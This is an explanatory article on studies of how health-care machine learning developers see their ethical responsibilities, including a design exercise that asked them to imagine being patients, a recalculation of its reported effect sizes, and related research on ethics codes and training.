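Participant 26 seems to have been conscientious about one harm and dismissive of another. If the same developer can be both, spelling out who must deal with each harm makes more sense than trying to hire one type of developer and retrain the other.

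### What the team recommends

Nichol and colleagues conclude in *Not in my AI* (2023) that regulation that relies on developers may have limited success unless developers get education and guidance on how far their responsibilities extend and how to meet them. The guidance has to be specific, because general principles seem to have little effect. Nichol and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants considered the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, while making design decisions. The code had "no observed effect" compared with a control group.

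The team also suggests standards for evaluating models, such as common performance metrics. These would help with Participant 24's problem, because an insurer required to report recall would know how many valid claims it was denying. The standards would also have to specify which outcomes to measure and require results for each patient group. Otherwise, software like the cost-prediction program could pass.

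The team also recommends including people with deep clinical knowledge on development teams. They could catch misleading records and predictions that no clinician would use. But the interviews offer little direct support for this, since the team found no link between developers' backgrounds and their understanding of harms.

Nichol and colleagues want companies to align their values with those of their developers and give developers more say in design decisions. They acknowledge that this will be difficult when a company has a financial interest in the result, or when the product is meant to make care more efficient. They therefore say their findings support both government regulation and the critics who doubt that AI companies can evaluate themselves. This is their best-supported conclusion, because developers described conflicts with employers and customers that they didn't think they could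 resolve, and more training wouldn't give them the power to do so.

The 2023 paper also warns that self-regulation will face serious challenges if harms come from things that developers consider inescapable in health care and business. Yet den Braven and colleagues, including Nichol, Cho and Sankar, write in 2026 that "there is a need to rely more on self-regulation". They explain that the rules are still changing, and say in their conclusion that organisations may leave developers to deal with harms "without a clear mandate or guidance".

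The two positions are compatible if self-regulation is a stopgap while the government writes better rules. Relying on it long term would require evidence that developers and their companies can regulate themselves, and the interviews mostly suggest they can't. Developers' decisions matter more when there is little regulation, but developers still have no more authority over their employers or customers.

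Cho told Stanford Medicine that it is "hard to completely pin responsibility on developers" for how people use a product after its release, and that the companies and health systems ultimately have to take responsibility too. A sensible division would make whoever can prevent each harm responsible for it. Developers choose what a model predicts and often where to set the threshold, so they should have to explain and test those choices before release. After release, the hospital has the records that show how its own patients fare, so it should have to monitor the model and give someone the authority to turn it off.

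## A design exercise that asked developers to imagine being patients

For the later study, den Braven and colleagues wanted to rely less on direct questions about ethics. People may give answers that make them look good, and many find the questions hard because they rarely put their moral beliefs into words. A developer who tells an interviewer that patients come first may not think of patients at all while planning a product. So the team gave developers planning work and noted what they brought up.

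The team wanted to study the "principles-to-practice gap" between published ethical principles and everyday design decisions. Some researchers think developers lack usable information, and propose giving them simpler or better organised codes of ethics. Den Braven and colleagues object that this mistakes information about a solution for the solution itself. A developer may agree that software should be fair and still not notice that choosing what to predict is a decision about fairness. The team thinks developers first have to get used to noticing that their choices affect other people.

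### The experiment on a code of ethics

Doubts about codes of ethics rest partly on an experiment that Nichol and colleagues cited, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer, and to say what they would do in 11 short dilemmas. In one, they could copy the company's source code to a personal hard drive to work on it at home, or stay late at the office.

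The researchers randomly chose about half the participants to see the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the dilemmas, among either students or professionals.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds. Only 49 professionals saw the code and 56 did not, and a study that small would usually fail to detect a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points. The control group also got a reminder about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague one-line version. But a large effect on people's decisions would probably have shown up.

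In pilot interviews, McNamara and colleagues found that people might not remember ethical decisions they had made at work, or might be uncomfortable discussing them face to face, which is another reason to watch people instead of asking them. The researchers based one of the experiment's dilemmas on the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Nineteen students recognised the story, and none of them would agree to write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention the scandal were more willing. The students who recognised it may have cared more about ethics to begin with, but the result suggests that real cases might work better than general rules.

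### The three tasks

Den Braven and colleagues recruited 20 US developers who used electronic health records in machine learning. Forty-seven people took a screening survey, and the team invited 28. Twenty-two agreed to take part and 20 finished. Of those 20, eight worked in universities and seven in private companies, and 15 of the 20 were men. Each received a $500 gift card.

The developers met online in five groups of four for 90 minutes, though Stanford Medicine describes the sessions as two hours long. Most of the developers had never worked together. Cho and Sankar ran the sessions but mostly stayed in the background, and they said little about ethics in their instructions.

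All three tasks concerned prediabetes, in which a person's blood sugar is high but not high enough to count as diabetes. The first task was to plan a research project that used machine learning to study why so many Americans go on to develop diabetes. The second was to plan a tool that a health system could use to address the problem. The third was the same as the second, except that the developers were asked to imagine receiving their own care from that health system.

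That addition was the intervention. Psychologists call it an "imagine-self" prompt because it asks people to imagine something happening to themselves. An "imagine-other" prompt would have asked the developers to think about how a patient would feel.

For each task, the developers first wrote their ideas on virtual sticky notes, one idea per note. They then discussed the notes as a group, changed or deleted some, and put them in the order they would do the work. The developers only planned, so the study has no finished tools to compare.

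The team sorted the notes into five categories. "Problem framing" covered goals and modelling, and "data work" covered finding and preparing data. "Implementation" meant putting the tool into use. "Stakeholders" covered the concerns of people involved other than the developers, such as doctors or patients. "Social and ethical issues" included bias, privacy and whether people could trust the tool. A note could belong to more than one category. The team also coded transcripts of the discussions for remarks about how a decision might affect someone.

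### What changed in the third task

The developers wrote 370 notes that the team could code: 153 in the first task, 138 in the second and 79 in the third. The share of notes about stakeholders rose from 3.9% in the first task to 15.9% in the second and 65.8% in the third. The share about social and ethical issues rose from 3.3% to 7.2% and then to 29.1%.

The notes of one developer, Participant 1016, show the change. In the second task, the developer planned to identify stakeholders and "develop political capital to unblock data access and deployment". In the third, the developer wanted to make sure that the tool didn't lengthen waiting times or delay laboratory results. The developer's concern had shifted from people who might block the project to how the project could affect patients.

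The transcripts show a similar change. In the first task, 12 of the 20 developers talked about patients as sources of data, without mentioning any contact with them. In the second, eight talked about working with colleagues or experts outside their own team, up from one. In the third, ten spoke as if they were patients themselves. Only one, Participant 1005, had done so before, wondering in the first task what a doctor would measure at an appointment. In the third task, Participant 1005 wished for guardrails so that "the data could just help me and not manipulate me".

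Cho told Stanford Medicine that the developers "actually switched their entire perspective". That is too strong, since half of them never spoke as patients even when the scenario gave them that role. The magazine also reports that clinicians first came up in the second task, but Participant 1012 had already suggested working with the primary care team in the first.

### How large the change was

Den Braven and colleagues measured the size of each change with Cramer's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). They report 0.77 for stakeholders and 0.69 for social and ethical issues, and call both very large. Both figures are too high because the calculation leaves out the notes outside each category. The corrected figures below are this reference's calculation from the published counts.

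Thirty-eight of the 370 notes, or 10.3%, concerned social and ethical issues. If the task made no difference, about 10.3% of the notes in each task should have done so, which gives expected counts of 15.7, 14.2 and 8.1. The actual counts were 5, 10 and 23. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared gaps between actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

(5 − 15.7)²/15.7 + (10 − 14.2)²/14.2 + (23 − 8.1)²/8.1 ≈ 35.85

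The result, calculated from unrounded expected counts, is the chi-square that the team published. But a full test also includes the other 332 notes, whose actual counts were 148, 128 and 56, against expected counts of 137.3, 123.8 and 70.9. They add 4.10, for a total of 39.95. With two rows (in the category or not) and three columns (the tasks), Cramer's V is the square root of chi-square divided by the number of notes:

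V = √(39.95 / 370) ≈ 0.33

Dividing 35.85 by 76, twice the number of social and ethical notes, and taking the square root gives the published 0.69. The same mistake affects all five categories.

| Category | Task 1 (153 notes) | Task 2 (138 notes) | Task 3 (79 notes) | Published V | Corrected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | 104 (68.0%) | 93 (67.4%) | 18 (22.8%) | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Data work | 62 (40.5%) | 28 (20.3%) | 15 (19.0%) | 0.25 | 0.23 |
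| Stakeholders | 6 (3.9%) | 22 (15.9%) | 52 (65.8%) | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Implementation | 11 (7.2%) | 26 (18.8%) | 17 (21.5%) | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Social and ethical issues | 5 (3.3%) | 10 (7.2%) | 23 (29.1%) | 0.69 | 0.33 |

(The published totals for problem framing, stakeholders and implementation don't match the sums of their task counts. The published chi-squares fit the task counts, so the errors are probably in the totals.)

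After the correction, the change in stakeholder notes is still large, and the change in social and ethical notes is moderate. The fall in problem framing is slightly larger than the rise in social and ethical notes, although it looks like the smallest of the five changes in the published figures.

A second statistical problem, which is harder to fix, is that the tests treat the 370 notes as independent even though they came from 20 people in five groups. A developer who cares about privacy may write several notes about it, and others in the group may then write about it too. The p-values therefore make the results look more certain than they are. The team also pooled the notes from all the groups, so readers can't tell whether all five groups changed or whether one or two talkative groups account for much of the result.

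### Other explanations for the change

Every group did the tasks in the same order, and den Braven and colleagues acknowledge that growing familiarity may explain some of the change. By the third task, the developers had already planned the same tool once and a similar project before that. They had little reason to write down again that they needed good data, and problem framing notes fell from 93 to 18. Having already covered the technical points, they may have had more time for patients and ethics. This would raise the percentages even if nobody became more concerned about either.

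It can't fully explain the percentages, though, because the number of social and ethical notes rose from 10 to 23 while the total number of notes fell. But developers who had run out of technical ideas might have turned to ethics without any prompt. Stakeholder notes had risen from 6 to 22 before the developers were asked to imagine being patients.

Another problem is that the prompt asked the developers to imagine being patients, so it is unsurprising that they wrote about patients. A note such as Participant 1011's "What does my doctor think of this tool" may show only that the developer followed the instructions. The social and ethical notes are better evidence because many go beyond the prompt. Participant 1006, for example, thought that trusting an automatic diagnosis was risky and asked, "What is the backup plan?" The scenario, as the paper describes it, did not mention wrong diagnoses.

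The developers may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Cho and Sankar avoided direct questions about ethics, but they twice asked the developers to compare their answers across tasks, which suggests that the answers ought to differ. Some of the most encouraging remarks came in response to these requests. Participant 1006 may well have been sincere in saying that the third task was about "what would it feel like for a patient to go through whatever we design", but the remark was an answer to a question about change.

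Control groups would help with most of these problems. The team could randomly assign some groups to repeat the second task with no new prompt, and others to think about a patient who is not like them. If the groups that only repeated the task wrote just as many notes about ethics as those asked to imagine themselves as patients, the imagine-self prompt would have added nothing. The trial would need far more than five groups, since people in the same group influence each other.

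It would be unfair to fault the team for not running such a trial at this stage, because the grant's abstract on Grantome states the aim as "to explore the feasibility" of group exercises. The study shows that they are feasible, since developers accepted the fictional jobs, worked together and produced plans that the researchers could analyse. Den Braven and colleagues also say that their comparison of the transcripts does not establish cause, but they are less careful elsewhere, writing that the prompt "substantially changed" what developers said about patients.

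### Whether developers can stand in for patients

Imagining themselves as patients can help developers improve a design. Participant 1016 said that if you know you differ biologically from most of the people in the data, "you may be incentivized to make the model generalize better". Prompted this way, a developer with a rare condition might insist on testing the tool on patients who have it, when they might otherwise have been satisfied with good average results.

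But this motive protects only patients who resemble the developer. Participant 1017 called being a patient "a major conflict of interest", because "what I consider important could bias the model", and sensibly planned to pay extra attention to fairness and to people unlike themselves. However, this participant had already raised bias in the first task. A developer who had never thought about bias might not make the same correction.

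The danger is greatest when developers lead very different lives from the patients. A well-paid data scientist who imagines using the same health system may picture a short drive and a flexible schedule, and overlook the obstacles to getting care that may have lowered Black patients' costs in the care management data. The exercise could make the developer more confident about what patients need but no better informed.

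In *PerspectiveCoach*, Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman (2026) cite a similar criticism, that developers should reflect on who they are "instead of pretending they are [the user]". They built a chatbot that gives developers a real user's complaint and asks them to restate it in their own words. The chatbot points out when a developer copies the complaint or adds a moral judgment. Eighteen developers tried it with a post about the online harassment of Muslim women during Eid. Their restatements got closer to the original over several attempts, and they rated the tool highly.

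That study measured how well developers could repeat a concern and whether they found the exercise useful. It did not test whether they would design anything differently, so it can't show that listening works better than imagining. But a developer who starts from a real complaint may learn something they could not have imagined. Cho's exercise could offer the same benefit if developers wrote down what they would want as patients and were then shown what patients with prediabetes actually said.

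### From a hypothetical exercise to real work

A developer planning an imaginary tool doesn't have to delay a release or tell a manager that months of work need to be redone. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), in *Power and Play*, give some reason to think this matters. They asked three company teams and a group of activists, 16 people in all, to play a card game about what could go wrong with AI products. Unlike most of Cho's participants, the members of each team already knew each other.

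The game made people talk more freely. One player told colleagues for the first time about having worked on a robot that killed its operator, although the team often discussed safety. But participants doubted that such openness would carry over to their own products. One, recalling earlier ethics training based on hypothetical cases, said "you see a very different behavior" when people start discussing their own projects. They become defensive, the participant said, and stop listing everything that could go wrong. A manager's presence could also make people less willing to criticise.

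Widder and colleagues did not track what the teams did later, so their doubts rest on what participants said. Still, several developers in Cho's earlier interviews described conflicts with employers, and the diabetes exercise did not include such conflicts. Some players in the card game found colleagues who shared their concerns, which could help because it is easier to object to a design when someone else in the room will agree.

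Cho wants training that makes developers think about their own responsibilities and anticipate harms while they are designing a product. She told Stanford Medicine that she would eventually like to run the exercise in workplaces, with developers using software they are building. Den Braven and colleagues also say they plan to test it in real work. A good way to test it would be to track what teams do afterwards, such as whether they check their model's results for different groups of patients or change what it predicts.

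Peter Washington took part in the exercise as a graduate student at Stanford and now includes ethics lessons in the computer science classes he teaches. The lessons cover trade-offs, such as the one between accuracy and privacy, since more details about a patient can improve a prediction but also reveal more about that person. His example is encouraging, but he credits his dealings with Cho and others at Stanford's bioethics centre, so it is only weak evidence of what one session can do.

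Other evidence on training is also only suggestive. In *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, Goldenkoff and Cech report that in a survey of more than 500 working engineers, those with formal ethics training were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have acted on one. The training may have helped, but people who already care about ethics may also be more likely to take it. Washington told Stanford Medicine that ethics is usually an elective in computer science, if it is taught at all.

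Developers seem to want help with ethics. Some of the academic developers interviewed by Fantus and colleagues had learned about ethics mainly from journal reviewers who criticised their papers after the work was finished. They asked for checklists, real cases to work through and bioethicists on their teams. A bioethicist who joined a project early could raise the questions that Cho's third task was meant to prompt, and keep raising them after the training session.

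The team also interviewed each of the 20 developers for 30 to 45 minutes before the exercise and again afterward. Those interviews might show whether individual developers changed their views or only talked about different things because the task had changed. Den Braven and colleagues say they will report the interviews separately. As of early December 2026, the team does not appear to have published the interviews or a workplace trial.
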